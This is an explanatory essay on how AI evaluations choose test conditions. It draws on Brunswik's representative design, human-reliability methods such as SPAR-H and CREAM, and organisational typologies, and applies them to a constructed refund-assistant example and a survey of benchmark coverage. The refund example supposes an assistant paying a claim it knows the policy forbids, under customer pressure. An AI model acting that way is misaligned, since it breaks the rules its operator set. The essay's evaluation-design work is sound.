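# Choosing test conditions for AI evaluations with typologies of task situations

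## What is a deployment condition, and why does an evaluation have to choose some?

An AI evaluation is a test of how an AI system behaves, usually run to help decide whether to release or use the system. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behavioural properties of AI systems, and their impact on society, to inform decisions about their use. Anticipating is the hard part, because testers watch a system for some hours in circumstances they have arranged, and someone then relies on the result for months outside those circumstances.

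Many of the systems now being tested are agents, AI systems that work towards a goal over several steps and act on their surroundings, for instance by searching files, sending messages or making payments. An agent can run into deadlines, locked accounts and colleagues who disagree, so the circumstances around its task can affect the outcome in many more ways than for a system that only answers questions.

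A condition is the set of circumstances in which an agent does a task. Adding up a column of expenses is the same task when ten minutes are left and half the receipts are missing, but the condition is harder. A deployment condition is one that the system meets in real use. Conditions differ along dimensions, such as time pressure and the completeness of the information. Each dimension has levels, such as "slack deadline" and "tight deadline" for time pressure. A typology is a set of dimensions and levels that people use to classify task situations, and a cell is a combination of one level from every dimension. The number of cells is the product of the number of levels in each dimension, so two dimensions of two levels each make four cells, and five dimensions of three levels each make 243.

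Conditions can affect both a system's capability, which is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do when several courses are open to it. Burden and colleagues draw a similar line between performance, meaning the ability to complete tasks, and behavioural features such as preferences and tendencies. Missing receipts may leave an agent unable to work out the right total, which is a matter of capability. A short deadline may leave the agent able to work out the total but more likely to make up a figure, which is a matter of propensity. Either problem can produce a wrong total, but the two need different fixes.

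### Conditions that a test leaves unstated

Every test runs under some condition. A prompt without a deadline sets time pressure to zero, and a prompt that contains every relevant document sets how much information the model has. The tester chooses these levels, even if they don't realize it.

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions usually chosen for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare AI systems. In many benchmarks, the agent is given a stated objective, has the relevant information in the prompt or can retrieve it, already has the authority to act, and works in surroundings that stay much the same until it finishes. Often the agent's own actions are the only source of change. Barres and colleagues call this setting the "null value" of the organisational conditions. It is easy to overlook because it is part of the test's format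 and is not stated in the wording.

Barres and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who must determine the service date of a group of workers after a merger. The task may be trivial once the employee has the right documents and knows which of them prevails. In a real company, the answer could depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and several former employees. Some of these sources may contradict each other, some of the information may be confidential, and a close deadline makes it matter whom the employee asks first. Barres and colleagues separate the technical difficulty of the calculation from the organisational difficulty of obtaining its inputs, and argue that either can be high while the other is low. A benchmark question that supplies all the documents measures only the technical difficulty. Fewer than a quarter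 of the prominent benchmarks they reviewed claim to cover any organisational dimension.

Burden and colleagues explain that constant test conditions let a tester attribute a difference in scores to the systems themselves. Barres and colleagues grant that holding conditions constant can be essential for isolating technical capability, and that environments which other actors can alter are harder to score reliably and fairly. Testers often simulate those other actors with language models, but it is still unclear whether the simulations are valid stand-ins for people. A fixed setting also limits the comparison to one cell. If system A beats system B where all the information is at hand and nobody else has to approve, system B might still do better where a manager must sign first.

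### A refund assistant and its four cells

In a constructed example, a shop uses an AI assistant to settle refund claims. The assistant reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the shop's policy (refunds within 30 days of purchase), then pays or refuses the claim and writes a reply. The shop has given it two objectives, to satisfy the customer and to follow the refund policy. It fails when it pays a claim that the policy excludes or refuses one that the policy allows.

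Two dimensions describe the conditions. The deadline may be slack or tight. The objectives agree when the customer wants something that the policy permits, and they conflict when the customer wants something that it forbids. Together these give four cells:

| | Objectives agree | Objectives conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Slack deadline | Customer asks for a refund after 20 days; the assistant has until the evening | Customer asks for a refund after 40 days; the assistant has until the evening |
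| Tight deadline | Customer asks for a refund after 20 days; the chat closes in two minutes | Customer asks for a refund after 40 days; the chat closes in two minutes |

The border between task and condition is partly a convention, so a claim made after 40 days could be called a different task from one made after 20. Here the work is the same in both columns, since comparing 40 with 30 is no harder than comparing 20 with 30. The columns differ in whether the correct answer will please the customer. The right-hand column therefore mostly tests propensity, because an assistant may pay a claim it knows is late.

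Someone who writes a quick test for this assistant will probably put the policy in the prompt, add a valid claim and leave time out. That test belongs in the top left cell of the table. It also fixes many conditions that the table leaves out: the order record is complete, the payment system works, and the assistant needs no one's permission to pay. A typology makes only some of the tester's choices explicit.

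### Brunswik's representative design

Psychologists argued about how to choose test situations long before anyone tested AI agents. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, states the underlying rule that one may generalise only to the circumstances or objects one has sampled. Hammond's former teacher, the perception psychologist Egon Brunswik (1903–1955), objected that his colleagues applied this rule to the people they tested but ignored it for the situations they tested them in, which he called a double standard.

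Brunswik's favourite examples came from research on whether people can judge intelligence from a face. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), he cites a 1918 study in which 63 judges assessed only 12 people. Another researcher drew a general conclusion from a newspaper story about a crowd that could not tell a railroad president from a criminal when the two sat on a stage, which is a sample of two faces however large the crowd. In Brunswik's own experiment, 25 judges rated photographs of 46 students, and he calculated the uncertainty across photographs as well as across judges. The correlation between ratings of two different traits had a standard error (how far a result would typically shift with a fresh sample) of .09 across photographs and .04 across judges. The two figures come from slightly different versions of the measure, but the uncertainty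 was larger across the people being judged, whose sampling his colleagues neglected. He suspected that situations differ from one another more than people do, in which case it matters more to sample situations well. Similarly, a tester who runs one claim through the refund assistant a thousand times learns very precisely how it handles that claim, but little about how it will handle the next one.

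Brunswik also criticized the standard laboratory method, which he called systematic design. The experimenter varies one factor in even steps and holds the others constant. In life, factors are correlated, and this method either makes the correlation perfect or removes it. In his example of the first problem, observers compare the lengths of two halves of a bar, both at the same distance from the eye. Because the distance is fixed, the physical length and the size of the image on the retina are perfectly correlated, so the experimenter cannot tell which of them the observer responds to. Factorial designs, which test every combination of levels equally often, remove the correlations. Brunswik describes an experiment on string pulling in rats that combined five variables at three levels each, with one rat in each of the 243 cells, so that none of the variables was correlated with any other.

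Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) point out in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* that such a grid can contain combinations that never occur outside the laboratory. Brunswik's deeper worry was that people learn which signs go together in their surroundings and rely on one when another is missing, so an experiment that breaks these links changes the process it is meant to study. Whether AI agents rely on such links in the same way is an empirical question. In the shop, many late returns might arrive at once after Christmas and lengthen the queue, so conflicting objectives and tight deadlines would occur together. A test with 25 claims in each of the four cells removes that connection.

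Brunswik's alternative, representative design, is to sample situations from the environment as one samples people from a population. In a study he published in 1944, an experimenter followed one student through her daily routine for four weeks, stopped her at random intervals and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The experimenter then measured the object. Of the 174 situations this produced, Brunswik analysed the 93 in which the object lay square to her line of sight. The sizes ranged over about five powers of ten, and her estimates correlated with the true sizes at about .99. Brunswik then used statistics to separate influences that systematic design would have separated in advance. After he controlled for the size of the retinal image, the correlation was still .98.

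The study also recorded how the variables were related in one person's surroundings. Physical size and retinal size correlated at .70 across all 93 situations, but only at .14 across the 59 objects larger than ten centimetres. The correlation therefore depends heavily on which situations one counts, and Dhami and colleagues report that Brunswik conceded he had not precisely defined the population of situations. An evaluator has the same problem with "real use", which could mean this shop's claims in January or all shops' claims in a year.

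Hammond records two standing objections from experimental psychologists. The first is that sampling situations is impossible, or at least too laborious, though he thought recordings and simulation were steadily weakening this objection. The second is that many experimenters do not want to generalise beyond the laboratory, because they only want to know what happens under the conditions that test their hypothesis. Hammond saw an impasse here. The second objection seems sound for those experimenters, but it does not apply to someone who tests a product to predict how it will behave with customers.

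The term "ecological validity" regularly causes confusion because it has two meanings. Brunswik used it for how well a cue predicts a property that one cannot observe directly. Dhami and colleagues give the example of a judge who must guess whether a defendant will abscond on bail, where the ecological validity of the defendant's community ties is their correlation with absconding. In the shop, it could be how well a polite message predicts a valid claim. Most people now use the phrase for the realism of an experiment, or for how far its results generalise. Hammond regards that as a corruption of the concept, whereas *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, credits the newer sense to the psychologist Martin Orne and defends both. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, give more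 practical advice, which is that researchers should specify the particular context they are interested in and stop asking for experiments that are more "ecologically valid". A typology is one way to do that, because "tight deadline, conflicting objectives" is a more informative description of a test than "realistic".

### Estimating how often a system fails, and finding where

The shop's manager wants to know how often the assistant will fail next month, while the assistant's developer wants to know which conditions make it fail in order to fix it. Both need a sample of conditions, but the same sample will rarely suit both.

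For the manager, Brunswik's method is the right one. The test claims should follow the deployment mix, the share of real use that falls in each cell at a given site and time. Wolf (2005), in *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design*, quotes a 1955 passage in which Brunswik asks for comfortable conditions, manageable troubles and "a due proportion of risks". Here, a due proportion means that hard cases should appear in the test as often as they do in the shop.

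The same sample is a poor choice for the developer. Suppose one cell accounts for 2 per cent of claims. A random sample of 100 claims will contain two of them on average, and about 13 per cent of such samples will contain none (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). The assistant could fail every time in that cell and still pass the test. A developer who suspects that the assistant fails there would do better to draw 25 of the 100 claims from that cell, even though this is more than twelve times its natural share. Dhami and colleagues mention a proposal of this kind by the psychologist Mats Björkman, who wanted samples biased towards the aspects of the environment that matter most for people's adaptation to it.

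The developer faces another problem besides rarity. If late claims nearly always come with long queues, a representative sample of the shop's work will show failures where both are present, but not which of them is responsible. The bar experiment had the same problem, except that here the two conditions occur together naturally. Statistical correction afterwards works only if the sample contains enough claims with one condition but not the other. The even grid that Brunswik criticised therefore has an advantage for finding causes.

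Burden and colleagues find a related split in AI evaluation. Benchmarks usually report an aggregate, such as mean accuracy over a set of tasks. Safety testers more often look for the worst case by designing tasks to provoke it, and the failures they find are concrete enough to fix. But finding no failures this way does not establish that the system is safe, and the number found does not show how often customers will encounter them. To get from the developer's 25 claims per cell to the manager's figure, someone has to weight each cell's result by its share of the deployment mix, which requires the shop to count its claims in each cell first.

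## Which dimensions do existing typologies use?

The two dimensions in the refund example, deadline and agreement of objectives, were chosen for convenience. A tester who wants a fuller set can borrow from psychologists, organisation theorists and safety engineers, who have listed dimensions of task situations for decades, mostly with human workers in mind. Some wanted to describe the situations in which people work, and others wanted to predict how people would judge, behave or fail in them. A descriptive list can suggest what to vary in a test, but only a predictive list backed by evidence gives a reason to expect that the variation will change the result.

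### Decisions outside the laboratory

Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly (1993), in *The Reinvention of Decision Making*, helped to found research on naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in their usual surroundings. They listed eight features of those surroundings:

- ill-structured problems
- uncertain, dynamic environments
- shifting, ill-defined or competing goals
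- a series of actions and feedback instead of a single choice
- time stress
- high stakes
- several people involved
- organisational goals and norms

The list was meant to show what laboratory research on decisions had left out. In a typical experiment, a student chose once between options the experimenter had specified, with little at stake and nobody else involved.

Researchers drew the eight features from their experience of field studies, without a formal procedure for finding or separating them. Field studies do support the claim that people decide differently in settings with these features. Gary Klein and his colleagues, for instance, found that fire commanders rarely compared options and mostly carried out the first workable one that came to mind. But many of the eight features occur together at a fire, so we cannot tell from these results how much each one contributes.

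Some of the features also combine two dimensions. A tester building cells would have to split "uncertain, dynamic environments" into uncertainty and change, because either can occur without the other. An order record can be incomplete even if nothing changes while the refund assistant works, and prices can change every minute even if everyone knows them exactly.

Hammond, Brunswik's former student, tried to predict how people think from the properties of the task. His cognitive continuum theory places judgement on a line from intuition to analysis, with mixtures of both in between. People tend towards intuition when a task presents many overlapping cues at once, they have to judge the cues by eye, and time is short. They tend towards analysis when a task presents a few reliably measured cues one after another, there is a known rule for combining them, and there is plenty of time.

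Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1987) tested the theory in *Direct Comparison of the Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition in Expert Judgment*. Twenty-one highway engineers judged three qualities of roads (appearance, safety and traffic capacity) in three ways (from film strips, from bar graphs and by constructing formulas), which made nine tasks. The researchers scored each task on an index of task properties and the engineers' judgements on an index of thinking style. The two scores tended to rise and fall together, and the engineers tended to be more accurate when their style matched the task.

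This evidence is stronger than the support for Orasanu and Connolly's list, because the task index could have failed to predict the style of judgement. But the study covered only one small group of experts, and because the index merges many properties, we can't tell which of them mattered. It is also unclear whether an AI model has anything like two styles of judgement. The list of task properties is therefore easier to reuse for AI evaluations than the prediction.

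### Task complexity

Other researchers looked for the properties that make a task complex, whoever does it. Robert Wood (1986), in *Task Complexity*, described a task by its products, the acts that lead to them, and the information cues that a person must attend to during those acts. Component complexity is a count of acts and cues. Coordinative complexity concerns the relations among them, such as the order and timing of the acts. Dynamic complexity arises when those relations change during the task. For component complexity Wood gave a formula:

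TC₁ = Σⱼ Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ

Wᵢⱼ is the number of cues that act i of subtask j requires. Suppose settling a refund is one subtask with three acts. Looking up the order requires one cue (the order number), checking the claim requires three (the purchase date, today's date and the 30-day limit), and writing the reply requires two (the decision and the customer's message). The component complexity is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, and it is the same whether the customer makes the claim 20 or 40 days after the purchase.

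Donald Campbell (1988) reviewed earlier definitions and chose four task properties: several possible paths to a result, several desired results, conflict between those results, and uncertain links between paths and results. Each can be present or absent, which makes 2⁴ = 16 types of task. Campbell grouped these into simple tasks, decisions, judgements, problems and "fuzzy" tasks. The refund assistant has two desired results, a satisfied customer and a correctly applied policy, which are compatible at 20 days but conflict at 40. Campbell's scheme therefore separates the two columns of the refund table, which Wood's count does not. However, it treats the conflict as part of the task, while the refund table treats it as a condition.

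Both authors based their schemes on earlier research and did not test them in new experiments, so the schemes are closer to definitions than to findings.

Kim and Soergel (2005), in *Task classification scheme*, collected task properties from dozens of such works and separated those intrinsic to the task, such as complexity and goal clarity, from extrinsic ones, such as urgency, risk and the performer's autonomy. They list familiarity separately, as a relation between the task and its performer. Giving two AI models the same task therefore doesn't make it equally familiar to both. A claim form, for example, may have appeared thousands of times in one model's training data and never in the other's.

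### Performance shaping factors

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates the probability that a person will fail at a task, chiefly for risk assessments of nuclear power plants. Its methods describe conditions with performance shaping factors, such as the available time or the quality of written procedures, and most turn each factor into a number. Baweja, Coles and colleagues reviewed several of these methods for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and interviewed eight experts who had developed or studied them (*Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, 2023).

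SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk HRA, has eight factors: available time, stress, experience and training, complexity, ergonomics, procedures, fitness for duty, and work processes. Its developers started from a model of how people process information and took the size of each factor's effect from a literature review.

CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, uses nine conditions: the adequacy of the organisation, working conditions, the interface between operator and machine, procedures and plans, the number of simultaneous goals, available time, time of day, training and experience, and how well the crew works together. The analyst judges whether each one worsens performance, improves it or makes no difference, then counts the conditions in each category. The analyst uses a table to convert these counts into one of four "control modes", from strategic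 to scrambled, and adjusts the probability of failure according to the mode. CREAM also accounts for conditions that depend on each other. Working conditions, for example, depend on five of the others. If four of those five push performance in the same direction, the analyst adjusts the rating for working conditions in that direction too.

Methods differ widely in how many factors they use. Boring, a researcher at Idaho National Laboratory, reports a range from one to 50 or more, and says it is unclear how much the longer lists have improved the analyses. The developers who spoke to Baweja and colleagues generally agreed that only a few factors significantly affect any given action, although which ones matter depends on the situation.

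### A SPAR-H estimate, step by step

A SPAR-H analyst first classifies the task as a diagnosis, which has a base error probability of 0.01, or an action, which has one of 0.001. The analyst then picks a level for each of the eight factors. According to Boring and Blackman, the levels typically stand for nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and some factors also have a level for enhanced performance. Each level has a multiplier, which is 1 for the nominal level. The estimated error probability is the base probability times all eight multipliers.

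Suppose an operator has to diagnose a fault with barely enough time (×10) and poor procedures (×5), while the other six factors are nominal:

0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5

High stress (×2) raises the result to 1.0, which would make failure certain. If the fault is also highly complex (×5), the result is 5.0, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases in which three or more factors are worse than nominal. With p₀ for the base probability and C for the product of the multipliers, the corrected estimate is

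p = p₀C / (p₀(C − 1) + 1)

With the first three bad factors, C is 100 and p is 1 / 1.99 ≈ 0.50. With all four, C is 500 and p is 5 / 5.99 ≈ 0.83. The formula multiplies the odds of failure, p / (1 − p), by C instead of multiplying the probability. The base odds are 1 to 99, so a C of 100 makes them 100 to 99. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1.

A third bad factor triggers the switch to the corrected formula, which can leave the estimate unchanged or even lower it. In the example, the estimate is 0.50 with two bad factors and still 0.50 when high stress is added as a third. Barely enough time (×10) and low experience (×10) give 0.01 × 100 = 1.0, but adding high stress lowers the estimate to 2 / 2.99 ≈ 0.67, even though the operator is worse off.

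Multiplying factors assumes that each has the same proportional effect whatever the others are. For example, high stress doubles the probability of error both for an operator with enough time (0.01 to 0.02) and for one with barely enough (0.1 to 0.2), but the increase is one percentage point in the first case and ten in the second. So whether two factors interact depends partly on whether their effects are measured as ratios or differences. Anyone who reports that two conditions "do not interact" should say which they mean.

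IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method, uses an additive model. It adds up how far most of its factors exceed 1, adds 1 to the total, then multiplies by the base probability. For multipliers of 10, 5 and 2, the sum is 1 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 15, which gives an estimate of 0.15, against 0.50 from SPAR-H after correction. IDHEAS-ECA has its own weights and treats three factors separately, so this compares only the two forms of calculation. Additive estimates can also exceed 1. When Baweja and colleagues simulated IDHEAS, this happened in about 1 per cent to nearly 50 per cent of scenarios, depending on the type of failure.

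The developers interviewed mostly explained multiplication as a historical convention. The few studies that combined conditions, such as heat and noise, had mixed results but generally pointed to additive effects. Yet all but one of the developers believed the factors are interdependent.

Part of this disagreement may come from the word "independent". Two factors can have separate effects and still tend to occur together, or one can cause the other. A lack of time causes stress, so an analyst who marks both may count one difficulty twice. *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* (Groth, 2009) observes that almost every set of factors contains such interdependencies and that few methods offer a way to account for them. *Performance shaping factor dependency assessment* used aviation accident reports to identify 16 combinations in which one factor worked partly through another,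 but recommends that analysts allow for only the eight with the larger indirect effects.

### Tests against simulator data

The International HRA Empirical Study compared predictions from human reliability analysis (HRA) methods with the behaviour of 14 licensed crews handling accidents in a control-room simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The NRC published the overall conclusions. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the predicted failure probabilities were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another. The spread across methods and data was close to "three digits", which apparently means a factor of nearly 1,000. The quality of an analysis also depended heavily on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods lacked clear guidance.

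These findings concern HRA methods as a group, so they do not show that SPAR-H's multiplication is at fault. An analyst who picks the wrong levels would get a wrong estimate even from a correct formula. The number of crews also limits the test. If none of 14 crews fails, the true probability of failure could still be about 19 per cent (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). A study of this size can show that a method rates a hard task as easy, but it cannot check an estimated failure probability of 0.001. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) describes how simulator data can also be used to teach analysts which details of a scenario influence crews, so that they apply the methods more consistently.

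### Ratings of everyday situations

Personality psychologists took a different route and derived their dimensions from ratings. Rauthmann, Gallardo-Pujol and colleagues (2014), in *The Situational Eight DIAMONDS*, started from a set of 89 descriptions that people use to characterise situations. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying variables behind many correlated ratings, helped them to reduce these to eight dimensions:

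- Duty: a job has to be done
- Intellect: the situation calls for thought
- Adversity: someone faces threats or blame
- Mating: romance is possible
- pOsitivity: the situation is pleasant
- Negativity: it can cause bad feelings
- Deception: someone may be dishonest
- Sociality: people interact or form relationships

The researchers also found evidence that different raters agree about a situation and that the dimensions predict behaviour. This gives DIAMONDS a better empirical basis than most of the other typologies, but it has no separate dimension for time pressure or incomplete information.

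Factor analysis can only group the descriptions that researchers supply, and it tends to merge things that occur together. In the shop, it might combine late claims and long queues into a single "difficult claim" dimension. The ratings also record how a situation seems to people, so some dimensions may be hard to apply to an AI. Deception applies easily to the refund assistant, since a customer can lie about the purchase date, but Negativity has no obvious equivalent.

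### Typologies for AI systems

Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) complained in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* that AI researchers choose tasks case by case and have no general way to relate one task to another. An aeronautical engineer can change the wind speed in a simulation and understand what the change means for the aircraft. A theory that gave AI researchers a similar understanding of tasks would let them compare two systems that had done different tasks, without giving every system a standard test.

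The proposed theory of tasks should let researchers compare tasks, describe them more abstractly or concretely, estimate the time and other resources they need, measure their complexity, split them into parts, and construct new ones. The proposal also calls for measuring properties such as how much of its environment an agent can observe and control, how predictable and changeable that environment is, and how long feedback takes.

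Their sketch for physical tasks describes a world as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, plus a starting state, rules for how the state changes, and relations that always hold. One proposed measure compares the action sequences that complete a task with all possible sequences, which gives the chance that an agent acting at random would succeed. If a random agent has a 1 in 10 chance of completing each of two steps, its chance of completing both is 1 in 100, provided the first step does not change the chances at the second. SPAR-H's product relies on the same assumption.

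The measure also leaves out propensity. The refund assistant can pay or refuse, so a random agent is right half the time, whether or not the policy permits what the customer wants. Thórisson and colleagues exclude the agent's mind from the theory to avoid confusing the agent with its task. That makes sense for describing tasks, but as a result the theory alone cannot predict what an agent will prefer to do.

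Barres and colleagues start from organisation theory instead of physics. They define six dimensions of what they call the structure of work, meaning the conditions that a person or an AI agent faces before any means of dealing with them come into play:

- Task interdependence is how the task depends on other activities. It is pooled when activities contribute separately to a common result, sequential when one activity's output is another's input, and reciprocal when each supplies the other.
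- Information structure is the distribution, accessibility and character of the knowledge that the task requires. Sources may contradict each other, and some knowledge may be tacit, meaning that people cannot easily put it into words.
- Authority structure is who can request, decide, approve, override and oblige. The person with the formal right to decide may lack the knowledge that gives someone else effective control.
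- Temporal structure is the timing and order in which things must happen, including deadlines, waiting times and interruptions.
- Incentive structure is how far the actors' objectives agree or diverge, and what consequences their actions have for them.
- Environmental dynamism is how stable the relevant conditions remain while the work is under way.

In the shop, the warehouse might have to confirm that a parcel has arrived before the assistant can pay, which is sequential interdependence. A refund above a certain sum might need a manager's approval, which involves authority. If the manager takes an hour to reply, the temporal structure changes too. Barres and colleagues do not put the dimensions on a single scale of difficulty, and point out that adding actors need not make a task harder if the actors work largely independently.

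They treat the coordination this information structure requires, the governance mechanisms that help, and the outcomes as three separate layers. The distinction is useful for test design. An assistant with two contradictory order records faces the same information structure whether or not it can ask a colleague, but the two tests would be very different. The outcome layer covers conduct as well as results, so an assistant that pays the right amount without the required approval has still failed on conduct.

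Support for the six dimensions comes mainly from research on human organisations, which, for example, links different forms of interdependence to different ways of coordinating. Barres and colleagues also used the dimensions to code existing benchmarks, but this cannot show how strongly each one affects an AI agent's performance. They call the taxonomy preliminary and do not claim that it is exhaustive.

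### Where the typologies overlap

The table shows where the dimensions come from and how each typology treats five recurring subjects. A dash means the typology has no dimension for that subject.

| Typology | Origin of the dimensions | Time | Information | Goals | Change | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orasanu and Connolly | Field research | Time stress | Uncertainty, ill-structured problems | Shifting, ill-defined or competing | Dynamic environment, feedback | Several people, organisational norms |
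| Hammond | Theory of judgement | Brief or long | Number, overlap and reliability of cues | – | – | – |
| Wood | Analysis of task parts | Order and timing of acts | Number of cues | – | Relations between acts and results | – |
| Campbell | Review of definitions | – | Uncertain links between paths and results | Several results, possibly in conflict | – | – |
| SPAR-H | Model of cognition, literature review | Available time | Procedures, ergonomics | – | – | Work processes |
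| CREAM | Model of cognition | Available time, time of day | Procedures, interface | Number of simultaneous goals | – | Crew, organisation |
| DIAMONDS | Factor analysis of ratings | – | – | Duty | – | Sociality, Adversity, Deception, Mating |
| Thórisson and colleagues | Proposal based on physics | Time needed, feedback delay | Observability | States to reach or avoid | Dynamism | – |
| Barres and colleagues | Organisation theory | Deadlines, order, waiting | Distribution, access, contradiction | Agreement between actors | Stability of conditions | Interdependence, authority |

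Time and information are the most common dimensions. Only Barres and colleagues treat authority as a separate dimension, although Orasanu and Connolly's organisational norms come close. Only Orasanu and Connolly treat high stakes as a separate dimension, only CREAM includes time of day, and only SPAR-H includes fitness for duty. Recurrence is weak evidence that a dimension matters for AI agents, because most of the typologies concern people and some draw on the same earlier work. SPAR-H's base error rates, for example, were calibrated against older HRA methods. A dimension that appears only once may suit one particular purpose, as time of day suits the analysis of night shifts.

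Typologies often use the same word to mean different things. In SPAR-H, time means how long the operator has to diagnose a problem and act. Barres and colleagues also include when an action must happen relative to other people's actions, so an agent can have hours to spare and still miss the one moment when the manager is available. "Uncertainty" can mean that a cue is unreliable (Hammond), that an action may not lead to the intended result (Campbell), or that the situation itself is unclear (Orasanu and Connolly).

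Dimensions that involve conflicting goals are particularly easy to confuse. In the refund example, one assistant has two objectives that conflict, which fits Campbell's scheme. The incentive structure of Barres and colleagues mainly concerns different actors who want different things, such as a supplier and a buyer. CREAM only counts simultaneous goals, which may be compatible. A report that an agent "handles conflicting goals" could refer to any of these.

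The typologies also differ in how much they predict. SPAR-H and CREAM estimate the probability of failure from a description of the conditions. Hammond's theory predicts a style of judgement, and the DIAMONDS ratings help to predict human behaviour. The schemes of Orasanu and Connolly, Wood, Campbell, and Barres and colleagues describe situations or tasks without giving the size of any effect.

SPAR-H's multipliers don't transfer directly to AI agents, since stress and fitness for duty have no clear counterpart in software, and two minutes may be barely enough for a person but ample for a program. Its procedure is easier to reuse. A tester can define the levels in advance, state how much each should change the failure rate, choose a rule for combining them, and compare the predictions with new runs. The Halden study had only 14 crews for this comparison, but a tester can often run an AI agent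 hundreds of times under each combination of levels.

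## Which conditions do AI evaluations cover, and which occur in use?

A typology can serve as a checklist for existing tests. Barres and colleagues used their six dimensions this way, after collecting benchmarks from three kinds of source. Two public indices that track AI progress supplied 106 benchmarks, and 321 came from papers that six leading AI conferences selected for an award or a prominent presentation between 2023 and 2026. The other 166 came from the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta publish with new models, counting only benchmarks that at least two of the five companies had reported. Some benchmarks appeared in more than one source, so the total was 522.

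The coding has three levels. A benchmark *mentions* a dimension if its paper discusses the dimension anywhere, even just to say it was left out. It *claims* the dimension if the paper describes it as part of the benchmark's own tasks, environment or scoring. It *measures* the dimension if the paper also reports a separate result for it, such as a comparison of runs with and without it. Suppose a benchmark for refund assistants requires a manager's approval for large payments. It claims authority, but if a missing approval only lowers an overall score, readers can't tell from that score whether an assistant skipped the approval or misread the date. To measure authority, the benchmark's paper would have to report results for approvals separately.

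Of the 522 benchmarks, 312 (60 per cent) mention at least one of the six dimensions, 118 (23 per cent) claim one and 81 (16 per cent) measure one. About half of the 118 claim only one. The results hardly depend on how one defines a prominent benchmark, because 22 or 23 per cent claim a dimension in each of the three groups.

Barres and colleagues also coded 523 conference benchmarks whose title or abstract suggested a workplace, other actors who matter to the task, or a game. They chose this comparison set to be as favourable as possible. The table shows how many benchmarks in each set are claimed to include each dimension, and the form each dimension most often takes in the prominent benchmarks.

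| Dimension | Prominent (of 522) | Organisational or game-based (of 523) | Most common form among the prominent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | 19 (4%) | 165 (32%) | Human collaborator or simulated user (6 each) |
| Information structure | 66 (13%) | 272 (52%) | Conflicting sources (25) |
| Authority structure | 27 (5%) | 86 (16%) | Written policy or rules (11) |
| Temporal structure | 34 (7%) | 176 (34%) | Order of steps set by a process (13) |
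| Incentive structure | 44 (8%) | 194 (37%) | Adversary or attacker (12) |
| Environmental dynamism | 45 (9%) | 179 (34%) | World or system changes on its own (27) |
| Claims at least one | 118 (23%) | 402 (77%) | |
| Measures at least one | 81 (16%) | 300 (57%) | |

So tests with these conditions exist, but few are among the benchmarks that get the most attention. The 77 per cent is weak evidence of how common such tests are, because the selection favoured them.

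The share of prominent benchmarks that claim to cover a dimension has grown from 1 of the 49 published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 (33 per cent) published between January and October 2026. Part of this rise reflects a change in what the indices track, as their recent versions favour tests of agents.

### Deadlines and conflicts in the benchmarks

Someone who wants to test the refund assistant needs more detail than the totals for each dimension provide. Of the 34 prominent benchmarks that claim temporal structure, only 8 set a deadline within the task (about 1.5 per cent of the 522). Barres and colleagues counted a time limit only if the agent faces it as part of the task, so they excluded caps on computing time. Of the 44 that claim incentive structure, 6 have a user who wants something the agent should not give, like the customer who asks for a refund after 40 days. By this count, at most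 6 of the 522 could test an assistant with both such a customer and a deadline. The count may be a little low, because Barres and colleagues classified each claim by one supporting quotation, and a benchmark can contain more than one situation.

Coverage of authority is narrower still, because all 27 benchmarks described as covering it include only formal authority (the right to decide), not real authority (effective control). In a shop where the manager signs whatever the warehouse supervisor recommends, the manager has formal authority and the supervisor has real authority. An agent that asks only the manager may follow the rules and still miss the person who could settle the case. Information has a similar gap, because only 4 of the 66 benchmarks described as covering it have the agent need something that a colleague knows.

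A realistic task does not guarantee realistic conditions. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index consist of real professional work, but neither is presented as testing any of the six dimensions, because the agent works alone and receives its materials at the start. By contrast, τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, measures interdependence directly. It compares an agent that performs every step itself with one that must guide a simulated user through some of them. Guiding the user lowered the success rate by 18 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 25 per cent for o4-mini.

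### How far to trust the coding

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labeled the benchmarks by reading the paper on each one, or a web page where no paper existed. It did not read the tasks or the code. The count for a condition may be too low if some benchmarks include it but their papers don't mention it, as could happen with deadlines. The count may be too high if papers emphasize a condition that hardly appears in the tasks. The model had to support every positive label with a quotation, and Barres and colleagues removed labels whose quotation they could not find in the text. This check catches invented quotations, but not cases where the model misread a real one.

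Barres and colleagues repeated the coding for 40 benchmarks, and the two runs agreed on 94 per cent of the claim labels. If that figure counts every yes-or-no answer, it is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because most answers are no. Across all 522 benchmarks, only 7.5 per cent of the answers are yes, and two coders who said yes at random at that rate would agree about 86 per cent of the time. Six dimensions and 40 benchmarks make 240 answers, so the runs would have differed on about 14, while only about 18 would be yes at the overall rate. Repeating the coding with the same model also cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, and the published procedure includes no comparison with independent human coders.

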